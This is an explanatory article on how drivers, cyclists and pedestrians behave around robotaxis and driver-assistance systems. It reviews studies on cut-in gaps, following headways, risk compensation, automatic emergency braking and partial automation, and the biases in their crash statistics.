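Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who writes about automated vehicle safety, also warns in the same article that a big software change can introduce new faults. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and Streetsblog reports that they continued to do so after a software update. Waymo's comparison pools the miles from all its software releases, so a poor release could go unnoticed among years of good ones. Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool versions of a safety technology, that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it tests each release before deployment. But a pooled average can't easily rule out the new faults Koopman describes, particularly dangerous ones that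 have not yet hurt anyone.

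## How other road users behave around automated vehicles

Researchers have studied whether people drive, cycle or walk differently near a robotaxi, mostly by measuring how much space human drivers leave around automated vehicles. Crash rates can't show such changes. Drivers have been found to leave more space in some cases and less in others, but nobody has yet linked these differences to a rise or fall in crashes.

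### Why a car that always yields may invite people to take the gap

The best-known prediction is in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), which describes an imagined 2050 where self-driving cars are the norm and Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix are gridlocked. The article introduces a longer paper, printed in 2018, that treats crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both do worst if neither gives way.

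Suppose a pedestrian at a crosswalk gains b by stepping out instead of waiting, a collision would cause harm c, and the approaching vehicle fails to stop with probability p. Stepping out is worthwhile when b is greater than p × c. With a human driver, p is small but c is so large that the pedestrian often waits. If an automated car stops every time, p is almost zero and stepping out is nearly always worthwhile. According to a summary from UC Santa Cruz, pedestrians stepping out could slow automated cars so much in cities that fewer people adopt them, while the streets become better for walking.

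If automated cars always stop for pedestrians, people who take advantage of this by stepping out in front of them would mainly cause delay and would not be hurt. It becomes dangerous when the car can't stop in time, or when the human driver behind it doesn't expect it to brake. People who get used to stepping out in front of robotaxis might also start doing it in front of human drivers, and any crashes that result would not be in the robotaxi fleet's crash record.

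The argument also requires people to recognise an automated car. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports this caveat from Millard-Ball. If automated cars looked like all the others and made up a share α of traffic, the chance that the next car fails to stop would be (1 − α) × p. With α at 2%, that chance would be 0.98p, almost the same as with no automated cars, so people would have little reason to change their behaviour until the cars were common. But Waymo's cars have conspicuous sensors on the roof and sides, so people can treat them differently from the first day.

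Drivers face a similar choice at a junction with no traffic lights. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, studied all-way stops in recordings from Waymo's and Lyft's automated cars. At each moment they calculated which of two cars would arrive first if both kept their current speed. If the car that went first had been on course to arrive second, its driver may have pushed ahead.

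Human drivers appeared to do this more often to Lyft's cars, which drove more cautiously than Waymo's. At crossings, the hardest braking that Lyft's cars needed behind a human driver averaged 0.65 m/s², against 0.39 for Waymo's. This fits the idea that people exploit the more timid vehicle, but the companies recorded in different places, and the statistical evidence is less clear than it looks. The test compared arrival patterns when the automated car went first with those when the human did, and found a statistically significant difference only for Lyft. The measured difference at crossings was 0.18 for Lyft and 0.13 for Waymo, so Waymo's smaller sample probably explains much of the contrast in significance.

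### Cutting in front of a Waymo

A driver who changes lanes in front of another car relies on that car to make room. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tested whether drivers accept shorter gaps in front of a Waymo than in front of a human-driven car. The study used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short recordings of traffic around Waymo's cars.

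Their software searched 25,906 recordings from highways and arterial roads. It found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars within 75 metres of the Waymo. The gap is the distance from the rear of the car cutting in to the front of the car behind when the first car enters the lane.

| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
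| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The median gap was 21% shorter in front of the Waymo, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the gaps in the two groups overlap heavily. If you picked one cut-in from each group at random, the one in front of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time.

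The shortest gaps, under 5 metres, were less common in front of the Waymo. This doesn't fit well with the theory that drivers exploit it, because someone who counts on the other car to brake should also be more willing to take a very short gap. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking keeps such gaps from persisting. But they measured the gap at the moment of entry, before the Waymo had much time to respond.

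Speed could have caused the difference, since the cars that cut in front of the Waymo were going much faster. To check, Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gaps were 7.51 metres in front of the Waymo (291 cases) and 9.25 metres in front of human drivers (1,007 cases). Speed therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, although the speed band is fairly wide and they didn't match the cases on anything else.

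Lane position could affect the comparison with human-driven cars. Of the 706 cars that cut in front of the Waymo, 409 came from the right, and some of those drivers may have been joining from a ramp with little choice about where to merge. Traffic density could also affect it, because the human-driven cars were up to 75 metres away and sometimes in different conditions.

The hardest problem is that drivers can only take gaps that exist, and Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, found that Waymo's cars keep longer headways than human drivers do. Two groups of drivers with the same standards can end up with different median gaps if one group has different gaps to choose from. Separating willingness from opportunity would require a record of the gaps that drivers declined, which the study by Alhuraish and colleagues doesn't have. They acknowledge that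 they can't separate the effect of the Waymo's following distance from the intentions of the people who cut in.

The counts also don't show that drivers cut in front of Waymos less often, because each recording had only one Waymo but usually several human-driven cars. If the software had more than about 4.5 human-driven cars to check per recording, a typical one had fewer cars cut in front of it than the Waymo did.

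Some of the paper's safety claims are also doubtful. The car cutting in was typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than a human-driven car. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret this as a higher closing speed. But a faster car in front is pulling away, and the gap was closing in only 61 of the 706 cases. A 7.6-metre gap may well be safer than a 9.6-metre one if the smaller gap is growing and the larger one is shrinking. The paper contradicts itself about which car was faster, but most of its numbers fit the car cutting in being the faster one.

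There are two other signs of problems with the measurements. The median minimum distance during the manoeuvre was 12.1 metres in front of the Waymo, which is impossible if the gap at entry was 7.58 metres and both distances were measured bumper to bumper. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, just above the 0.5 seconds the software required, while the one example the paper describes in detail took 2.5 seconds. The two-metre difference may be real, but it needs to be confirmed with other data.

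### Following an automated vehicle

Several experiments have found that people follow automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. Yalda Rahmati and colleagues found this in 2019 with an automated Chevrolet Bolt. Soni, Reddy and colleagues tested 18 drivers in the Netherlands with a car that only appeared to drive itself (*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, 2022). The drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car, and left less room after they overtook it.

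In a 2022 study of Waymo's recordings, Xiao Wen and colleagues reported that drivers left shorter headways behind the company's cars too. According to Rahmani and colleagues, the study also found that these drivers followed more steadily and had longer times to collision, meaning the time until the two cars would hit if neither changed speed. Alhuraish and colleagues cite the same study as finding that they followed less steadily, which shows how easily these results get muddled when one paper cites another.

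Huang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Sharing the Road*, found that how people drive behind an automated vehicle depends on speed. They compared 229 cases of a human driver following a Waymo on a highway with 1,246 cases of a human driver following another human. The table shows how the drivers behind the Waymo differed.

| Speed of the car in front | Time gap behind a Waymo | Time to collision behind a Waymo |
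|---|---|---|
| Below 15 km/h | Shorter | Longer |
| 15 to 38 km/h | Shorter | No clear difference |
| 38 to 45 km/h | Shorter | Shorter |
| 45 to 85 km/h | No clear difference | Shorter |
| Above 85 km/h | Longer | Shorter |

Above 85 km/h, drivers left the Waymo more room, which suggests more caution, but closed in on it faster, which suggests more danger. Huang and colleagues think drivers may find it hard to anticipate an automated car's changes in speed. They also found that drivers who passed a Waymo kept 0.78 metres further to the side than those who passed a human driver, though they had only 37 passes of a Waymo and 26 of a human driver.

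Trust may explain some of the disagreement. In a field experiment by Xiangmo Zhao and colleagues, which Rahmani and colleagues describe, only drivers who believed in the technology followed an automated car more closely. If that is right, the average effect depends on how many such drivers a study recruits. It will also change as the public gets to know the cars, so an estimate from 2020 may not apply in 2027.

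Shorter headways don't necessarily mean that drivers have changed their habits. *Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) raises other explanations, including biases in the data that automated cars collect, differences between drivers, and the way the automated cars drive. A car that holds a steady speed is easier to follow closely, even for someone who would treat an equally steady human driver the same way. And if impatient drivers overtake a slow robotaxi while patient ones stay behind it, the followers are no longer a representative sample of drivers.

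It doesn't matter much for the city's safety whether people follow a robotaxi closely because they trust it or because it drives smoothly, since the fleet has changed the traffic either way. Sorting is different, because drivers who already tend to follow closely may be the ones who end up behind robotaxis, and they would have kept the same distance from any other car.

The evidence from all-way stops is more consistent and covers two companies' cars. Rahmani and colleagues found that when paths crossed, human drivers who went second after a Waymo needed peak braking of 0.69 m/s² on average, compared with 0.53 after another human driver. When paths merged, the figures were 0.89 and 0.58. The results for Lyft's cars were similar. Drivers may be unsure whether an automated car is about to go or wait, and so brake later. However, all of this braking was gentle, and the recordings contain no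 crashes.

### Drivers who only share the road with one

Most people who encounter a robotaxi are neither behind it nor cutting in front of it. *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* is one of the few attempts to measure its effect on them. It covers 50 cases in which a human driver followed another for five seconds before a Waymo came into the follower's view, less than 20 metres away. The researchers estimated how each follower would have driven without the Waymo by combining the records of up to 300 drivers who never had one in view within 20 metres.

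One paper predicted that seeing a Waymo would make people more cautious. The variability of the time gap differed from the estimate by about five times as much as in placebo tests, and the shortest time to collision by about twice as much. But the paper reports only the size of these differences, not their direction, so the drivers could have become more or less careful.

It is also unclear whether the Waymo caused the change. A Waymo often comes into view because someone has changed lanes or the traffic has bunched up, and either could affect following distances on its own. A Waymo's sensors also recorded all the comparison drivers, so some of them may have noticed it in a mirror or from more than 20 metres away, which would contaminate the control group.

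Drivers' margins can also change because they follow different vehicles. In a truck simulator study by Chen and colleagues, close following fell from 28.5% to 18.1%, and they explain the whole fall this way. Across the experiment, drivers kept gaps under 1.5 seconds for 28.3% of the time they spent behind cars, compared with 13.2% of the time they spent behind trucks.

The change in which vehicles drivers followed may not explain the whole fall in close following. If the rates of close following behind cars and behind trucks had each stayed constant, that change would have reduced close following by about 6 percentage points, but it fell by just over 10. The rate behind cars fell from 29.4% to 24.6%, and the rate behind trucks fell from 16.0% to 11.7%. Neither fall was statistically significant, so chance may account for the other 4 points, but drivers may also have become a little more cautious.

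The effect could reverse on real roads. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed light trucks and vans more closely than they followed cars. The simulator's headset may have made distances look shorter than they were, which could have led drivers to hang back from the trucks.

### How far to trust the Waymo recordings

The cut-in study, the studies by Huang and Wen, and the synthetic-control analysis all use Waymo's public recordings, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if their data came from independent sources. The recordings themselves may also be misleading.

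Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the dataset's vehicle tracks with footage of driverless robotaxis that the researchers filmed from a helicopter over Phoenix in January 2023. They found that the dataset contains too few short headways and too few abrupt decelerations. This is probably partly because Waymo's software uses later frames as well as earlier ones to work out where each vehicle was, which smooths the tracks and can remove the sudden movements that matter most for safety.

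Age is another problem. The motion dataset has contained the same 103,354 clips since its release in 2021, so it shows how people reacted to older software at a time when few had seen a robotaxi. The Phoenix footage is a small sample from one city, however, and Zhang and colleagues are careful not to blame the whole difference on errors in Waymo's data. (Three of them went on to use the dataset for the synthetic-control analysis.)

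The cut-in study compares gaps measured from the Waymo's own bumper with gaps between two distant vehicles. A Waymo presumably measures its own position much more accurately than that of a car 75 metres away, so the errors in the two sets of gaps may well be unequal. Unequal errors would distort the comparison more than equal ones, and a difference of two metres is small enough for this to matter. Researchers could find out whether the errors differ by filming both kinds of cut-in from above.

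### Whether shorter headways mean more crashes

If two cars are travelling at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the driver behind avoids a collision as long as the time gap is at least their reaction time. A short gap is therefore dangerous only when the car in front brakes hard. If a robotaxi brakes hard less often than people do, other drivers can follow it more closely and still run into it less often. That would fit the IIHS finding that other vehicles rarely run into the back of Waymo's cars.

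The same reasoning applies to cut-ins. At 50 km/h, the gaps in the speed-matched check come to 0.54 seconds in front of a Waymo and 0.67 seconds in front of a human driver. Most people would need longer than either to start braking, but an automated car can react sooner. The shorter gap in front of the Waymo may be safer for the two cars involved. Any added risk falls more on the driver behind the Waymo, who has to respond when it slows to restore its distance.

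Chen and colleagues' experiment shows why headways shouldn't be treated as a substitute for crashes. Close following fell by more than a third, but the rate of rear-end conflicts (moments when the driver was within 1.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead) didn't change. Conflicts mostly happened when a driver came up quickly behind a slower vehicle near a ramp, which has little to do with steady following distances.

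The simulator isn't a good guide to real crash rates. Chen and colleagues counted 113 conflicts, and the simulator logged a contact in 44% of them. That is about one contact for every 60 km of driving, far more than real drivers have.

If other drivers react only when they are close to a robotaxi, their reactions would have to be fairly large to cancel the fleet's benefit. In the earlier city example, robotaxis drove 20 million miles and avoided 64 crashes. Suppose four human-driven cars are near each robotaxi at any time. Those drivers cover 80 million miles near robotaxis and would normally have 320 crashes, so their crash rate would have to rise by 20% to cancel the benefit. This percentage doesn't depend on fleet size, because a larger fleet has proportionally more drivers near it.

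The evidence on headways makes a rise of that size seem unlikely, but nobody has measured it. The calculation also covers only what happens near robotaxis. If people carry new habits to streets without them, the far smaller break-even figures for the whole city apply again.

### Cars that smooth the traffic behind them

Some experiments automate a vehicle in order to affect how other people drive. In a test published in 2018, Raphael Stern and colleagues put more than 20 cars on a single-lane circular track. When people drove every car, stop-and-go waves appeared even though nothing blocked the road, because each driver braked slightly more than the one ahead. The researchers then automated the speed of one car. It kept a steadier pace and left room to absorb the braking in front of it, which damped the waves for all the cars. Fuel use across the group fell by up to 40%.

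An evaluator who compared the automated car with the others while it was smoothing the traffic would have found almost no difference, because all the cars were going round the same circle at nearly the same speed. In the terms of the first section, the direct effect was close to zero and nearly all the benefit was spillover. Suppose each car brakes hard ten times before the controller is on and twice afterwards. The overall effect is eight fewer instances of hard braking per car, but the difference between the automated car and the ordinary cars is zero.

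Stern and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the entire group before and after they switched the controller on, which gave them outcomes at two deployment levels. This comparison required a closed track with no other traffic, where nobody could overtake or cut in, and a short test in which little else changed. They measured braking and fuel use, not crashes. Smoother traffic should produce fewer rear-end collisions, but an experiment this short could not show that.

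On an open road, other drivers can undo the smoothing of stop-and-go waves by pulling into the gap a car leaves to absorb them. This is the same problem Millard-Ball described. In November 2022, a research group called CIRCLES drove 100 cars with experimental cruise control through the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The controllers had to smooth traffic without leaving gaps so wide that drivers in the next lane kept filling them.

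The researchers measured the benefit by tracking the other cars with cameras on poles along several miles of the highway. They reported that people appeared to use less fuel the closer they drove behind one of the controlled cars. Comparing drivers by this distance is better than comparing the 100 controlled cars with everyone else, because the benefit should appear in the cars behind. But if the smoothing reached far back through the traffic, even distant drivers would have benefited, and the comparison would understate the effect. Differences in traffic along the road could also bias it in either direction.

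If robotaxis calm the traffic behind them in a similar way, existing crash comparisons would miss that benefit too, because it would appear only as a lower crash rate for the human drivers used as the benchmark.

### The third brake light

The high-mounted third brake light, which the United States has required on new cars since the 1986 model year, shows how the estimated benefit of a safety device can change as the device spreads. Like a traffic-smoothing car, it works only by influencing other drivers, in this case by warning the driver behind.

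In trials with taxis and company cars in the late 1970s and early 1980s, cars with the extra light had about half as many rear-end crashes in which the struck car had been braking, the kind the light was meant to prevent. That would be equivalent to a reduction of roughly a third in all rear-end impacts. After the light became standard equipment, NHTSA evaluated it using police records from eight states. In its 1998 report, NHTSA estimated that the light reduced rear impacts by 8.5% in 1987, but by only 4.3% from 1989 to 1995.

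The usual explanation is that the light caught people's attention in the trials because it was unfamiliar, and stopped doing so when half the cars on the road had one. If so, the early trials correctly measured the direct effect at a very low deployment level, but that effect didn't last.

Spillover could also have shrunk the estimate. Drivers can see the light through the windows of the car in front of them, so they can tell when the car two ahead is braking. As more cars carried the light, cars without it would also have benefited from this earlier warning, and comparing the two groups would have understated the light's overall benefit. Alternatively, people may have come to rely on the light and reacted more slowly to older cars, which would have made the light look more effective than it was. We can't tell which of these happened from the decline from 8.5% to 4.3%.

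NHTSA still considered the light well worth its low cost, but a planner relying on the trial results would have expected about eight times the long-term benefit. Robotaxis drive such a small share of miles that most of today's evidence on how people behave around them is comparable to those early trial results.

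## How drivers change when the car assists them

Most automation on the road today assists a person who is still in charge of the car. If cars with such a system crash less often than cars without it, the system may be preventing crashes, but its drivers may also have changed how they drive, for better or worse. The difference may also have causes unrelated to the system, because careful people tend to buy safety features and drivers mostly switch assistance on where driving is easy.

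A driver-assistance system's effect on safety includes both what the system does and how drivers respond to it. The crash rate per equipped car also reflects differences between buyers and between roads, which are not part of that effect and can make a useless system look good.

How much drivers change their behaviour probably depends on the system. Automatic emergency braking does nothing until a collision is close, so most trips feel the same with or without it. Partial automation steers and controls the speed for miles at a time, leaving the driver to supervise.

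### How much extra risk cancels a benefit

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when something makes an activity safer. Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that the safety equipment US law had required since the 1960s, such as seat belts, had not reduced total road deaths. In his account, car occupants were more likely to survive a crash, but drivers responded by driving more dangerously, which led to more crashes and more pedestrian deaths.

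The transport researcher Fred Mannering explained the mechanism in a 2024 talk. The chance of an injury crash rises with speed, and a safety improvement lowers that chance at every speed. In *Perspectives on highway safety*, Mannering says a driver can keep to the old speed and get all of the extra safety, or drive faster and give up some of it for a quicker trip. Distraction works the same way, except that the driver gains time on the phone rather than a quicker trip.

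Suppose a device would prevent a fraction b of crashes if people drove as before, but they respond in a way that raises their crash risk by a fraction k. Their crash rate is then (1 − b)(1 + k) times the old one, and the benefit disappears when k = b/(1 − b). A device that would prevent 10% of crashes has no net benefit if drivers raise their crash risk by about 11%. If it would prevent half of all crashes, drivers would have to double their risk to cancel the benefit.

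Most devices prevent only one kind of crash, while careless driving can cause any kind. Suppose emergency braking prevents half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these are 20% of a driver's crashes. It then prevents 10% of all the driver's crashes, so if the driver becomes careless enough to raise the risk of every kind of crash by 11%, they are no safer than before. A study that counted only rear-end crashes would still find that they had fallen by 44%.

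Crash rates alone can't separate the device's effect from the effect of changes in driver behaviour, because both are unknown. If crashes fall by 40%, the device may prevent 40% of them while drivers behave as before, or it may prevent 50% while drivers take 20% more risk.

### Taxis, airbags and side airbags

In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied a Munich taxi fleet in which some cabs had anti-lock brakes and the rest had ordinary brakes. Anti-lock brakes let a driver keep steering while braking hard. Over three years, the two groups crashed at about the same rate. Observers who posed as passengers reported that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. Sensors also recorded more very hard braking in those cabs.

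The trial is good evidence that compensation can happen, since the drivers worked for the same company and had not chosen to buy the brakes. It may be weak evidence about ordinary motorists, because taxi drivers earn more by driving faster and spend all day learning what their brakes can do.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, studied individual motorists with airbags and anti-lock brakes. They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have these features, but the features had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. For airbags, the injury result is more informative because airbags can't prevent collisions. But the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that there was none, and the result depends on how well the statistical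 model separated the effect of the equipment from the effect of the careful drivers who tended to buy it.

Differences between buyers can be large. Mannering's talk lists IIHS estimates of how much side airbags reduce deaths: 45% in 2004, 37% in 2006, 31% in 2008 and 25% in 2010. Mannering attributes the decline to the safest drivers buying the airbags first. If the true effect was 25% throughout, the 2004 estimate would require the first buyers to have had a risk of death about 27% below that of other drivers, even without the airbags. That is plausible, but the early estimates presumably came from fewer crashes, so chance may explain some of the decline.

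Drivers seem rarely to cancel out the whole benefit of a safety measure. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat belt laws in the United States reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that belted drivers had become more dangerous to others. James Hedlund, in *Risky business* (2000), argued that people compensate mainly when they notice a safety measure, feel its effect, have something to gain from changing their behaviour and are free to change it. All four conditions held for the Munich taxi drivers, and they also hold for partial automation. Few of them hold for emergency braking that a driver may never have felt.

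### Crash reductions from emergency braking

The largest studies of emergency braking come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA. The partnership's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states to estimate how much emergency braking reduces crashes in which the equipped car hits the one ahead.

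| Severity of the crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

The overall reduction grew from 45.5% for cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for those of 2021 to 2023. Drivers may have come to rely on the system more, but if so, improvements in the technology outweighed the effect. Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes that injured them by much less, 8.5%.

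PARTS did not have mileage for most of these cars, so it used quasi-induced exposure. This method compares how often cars in a group hit the vehicle ahead with how often other vehicles hit them from behind. The second number serves as a measure of how much the cars are driven. If cars without emergency braking hit 100 vehicles for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it hit 50, the estimated reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead is 50%.

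This accounts for how much people drive, but not for how carefully. A careful driver hits fewer cars even without emergency braking, and probably gets hit from behind about as often as anyone else. PARTS tries to correct for this by adjusting for the driver's age and gender, and for whether police recorded alcohol or distraction.

The adjustment for distraction could hide some behavioural adaptation. If emergency braking makes people more willing to look at their phones, the resulting crashes are part of its effect, but the adjustment removes some of them from the estimate. The error may well be small, because police reports probably don't record most cases of distraction.

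### Getting hit from behind

A car that brakes suddenly on its own may surprise the driver behind. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017), an early IIHS study of 22 states, found that cars with both a collision warning and emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 50% less often, but other drivers hit them from behind 20% more often. Cars with only a warning, or with a simpler braking system that worked at low speeds, were hit from behind 12% to 13% less often.

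If the 20% rise still held, it would inflate the PARTS estimates. Equipped cars would be hit from behind 120 times for every 100 times other cars were, so they would seem to drive more than they do, and a true reduction of 50% would look like 58%.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested this with odometer readings from 8.6 million vehicles. Emergency braking reduced crashes in which the equipped car struck another vehicle by 50% per mile driven. The quasi-induced exposure method gave 48% for the same cars. Other drivers hit the equipped cars from behind 6% less often, with a confidence interval from 1% to 10%. A model that treated each vehicle separately gave a wider interval, from 14% less often to 3% more often.

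Neither interval comes close to a 20% rise. Newer systems may brake more smoothly, or the 2017 result may have had another cause. That study counted crashes per year of insurance cover, so if people who bought emergency braking drove more than others, they would have had more crashes of every kind.

The newer result is also mild evidence against one form of risk compensation, in which drivers wait for the car to brake for them. Such drivers would stop later and harder, and would presumably get hit from behind more often. But PARTS had no information on the drivers' age or sex, or on the roads they used, and gentler drivers may have bought more of the equipped cars.

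PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined when cars with driver assistance still run into the vehicle ahead. These cars made up more of such crashes than expected among older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads. Drivers may rely on the system too much in these situations, but simpler explanations are that sensors can fail to detect a car around a bend and that no braking system can stop a car quickly on ice. PARTS presents the results as associations to investigate further.

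Cars with and without emergency braking are becoming harder to compare as the feature becomes standard. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have now met their pledge to put it on nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. Once a feature is standard, careful buyers can no longer choose it while others go without, which removes one bias. But this leaves hardly any new cars without the feature, and PARTS already has to make a special correction for cars from 2020 onwards to avoid crediting emergency braking with the effects of other improvements in new cars.

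As emergency braking spreads, it also protects drivers who don't have it, because the car behind them is more likely to brake in time. Red light cameras cause some drivers to stop suddenly, and IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) estimates that the cameras would increase rear-end crashes at their intersections by 21% if no car had emergency braking, but by only 14% if every car did. Comparing how often equipped and unequipped cars get hit in the same year can't show this benefit, because both groups receive it.

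### Crash records for partial automation

The evidence for partial automation is much weaker than the evidence for emergency braking. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) examined whether partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that emergency braking and lane-keeping systems already prevent. It used police reports from 17 states and covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017.

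On freeways, Nissan Rogues with partial automation had about a quarter fewer relevant crashes per mile than Rogues with only the crash-avoidance systems. This suggested that partial automation helped, but Cicchino also checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where people rarely use it.

| Nissan crashes | Roads | Difference with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
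| Running into the car ahead | Freeways | 26% fewer | 0% to 45% fewer |
| Running into the car ahead | 35 mph or less | 43% fewer | 20% to 59% fewer |
| Leaving the lane | Freeways | 25% fewer | 0% to 44% fewer |
| Leaving the lane | 35 mph or less | 31% fewer | 7% to 49% fewer |

The differences were at least as large where the system should matter least, so the cars or their owners probably differed in some other way. Headlights may explain part of the gap, since some Rogues had much better headlights than others and the freeway gap in lane-departure crashes was larger in the dark. The people who paid extra for the system may also have been safer drivers.

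The difference between the two types of road is well within what chance could produce, so the table doesn't show that partial automation makes freeway driving worse. Cicchino knew each car's total mileage but not how much of it was on freeways. If owners of the system did more of their driving on freeways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they drove there less, and the benefit on freeways would be larger than it looks.

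BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with lane-keeping alone, but the true figure could be from 32% fewer to 17% more.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. In the 2021 analyses that Cicchino describes, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, found that emergency braking on the Nissan Rogue reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 8%, and that adding partial automation brought no further reduction. HLDI had previously reported early evidence that Nissan's partial automation was preventing crashes.

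For BMWs, the reduction in these claims was 13% with emergency braking and 25% when the car also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The larger reduction may have come from better emergency braking rather than cruise control. Cicchino later found that the emergency braking in BMWs with cruise control used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds. Two versions of emergency braking had therefore been recorded as the same treatment, which violates SUTVA. BMWs that also had partial automation showed no reduction beyond the 25%.

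When the 2024 results came out, IIHS (2024) quoted its president, David Harkey, comparing partial automation to power windows and heated seats. That is a reasonable summary of the crash records, but these studies could easily miss a real benefit because many owners hardly use the system. Cicchino cites data on General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free system for mapped freeways. Owners never used it in 28% of the cars that had it. In the others, it was on for an average of 40% of the miles where it could operate.

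If Super Cruise prevented 20% of crashes while it was on, crashes on those freeways would fall by only about 6% across all the equipped cars (0.72 × 0.4 × 20%). Cicchino's freeway data contained 69 lane-departure crashes by Nissan Rogues with partial automation, and a count that small typically varies by about 12% by chance.

Even a very good system would have a limited effect on total crashes. In 2021, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. A system that drivers used for half of their interstate miles could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those. The cars in these studies are early models, so the results may not apply to systems on sale now.

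### Attention as drivers get used to the system

Researchers have clearer evidence about what drivers do with partial automation. In a 2020 study, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed drivers for a month in cars that were new to them. Half the drivers had adaptive cruise control, and the other half also had a system that kept the car in the centre of the lane. According to Streetsblog USA's *Drivers More Reckless When Their Cars Have More ‘Safe’ AV Tech*, both groups drove much as usual at first, but as the weeks passed they looked away from the road, checked their phones and took a hand off the wheel more often.

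Streetsblog reports that drivers with lane centring became more than twice as likely to let their attention slip as those with cruise control alone. They were also twelve times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as people driving manually. A study lasting only a few days would have missed most of this.

Cicchino cites several other studies in which drivers looked away from the road for longer, or did other things more often, while partial automation was on. More recently, Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work—And Which Don't* reported from IIHS's test centre that some assistance systems may increase distraction. A field study of Cadillac drivers provides some evidence in the other direction, as hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions.

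Drivers who pay less attention when the car assists them don't necessarily crash more. Suppose a driver without assistance meets 100 hazards and misses one, which causes a crash. With partial automation, the car handles 90 of the hazards and leaves 10 to the driver. The driver's chance of missing each one would have to rise from 1% to 10% to cause as many crashes as before. These numbers are invented, but they show how attention can fall a lot while the crash rate hardly changes. None of the drivers in the IIHS study crashed, so it can't show whether automation prevents more crashes than inattention causes.

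When the system makes a mistake and the driver isn't watching, the result can be fatal. In 2018, a Tesla with Autopilot on followed the wrong line on a California highway and drove into a barrier at about 75 mph. Streetsblog reports that the driver, Walter Huang, was playing a game on his phone and never braked. He had complained to his family that the car behaved erratically at that spot.

Some of these habits may persist when the system is off. Mannering, who owns eight cars built between the 1960s and 2020, reported getting more distracted in the newer ones, though not driving them faster. After getting used to a display that warns of vehicles alongside, Mannering checked the side mirrors less and found it dangerous to go back to an older car. This is one driver's experience, but if such carryover is common, comparing miles driven with the system on and off makes partial automation look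 safer than it is.

### Switching the system on where driving is easy

The choice of roads can create a large apparent benefit even if nobody drives differently. According to Cicchino's study, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes, so a mile on an interstate was about a third as likely to involve a crash as a mile elsewhere.

Suppose the owners of one car model drive 100 million miles and have 400 crashes, divided between roads in these proportions. Their cars have a partial automation system that has no effect on safety. They use it for half of their interstate miles and 5% of their other miles.

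| | Miles with system on (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Miles with system off (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstates | 13.0 | 20 | 1.54 | 13.0 | 20 | 1.54 |
| Other roads | 3.7 | 18 | 4.86 | 70.3 | 342 | 4.86 |
| All roads | 16.7 | 38 | 2.28 | 83.3 | 362 | 4.35 |

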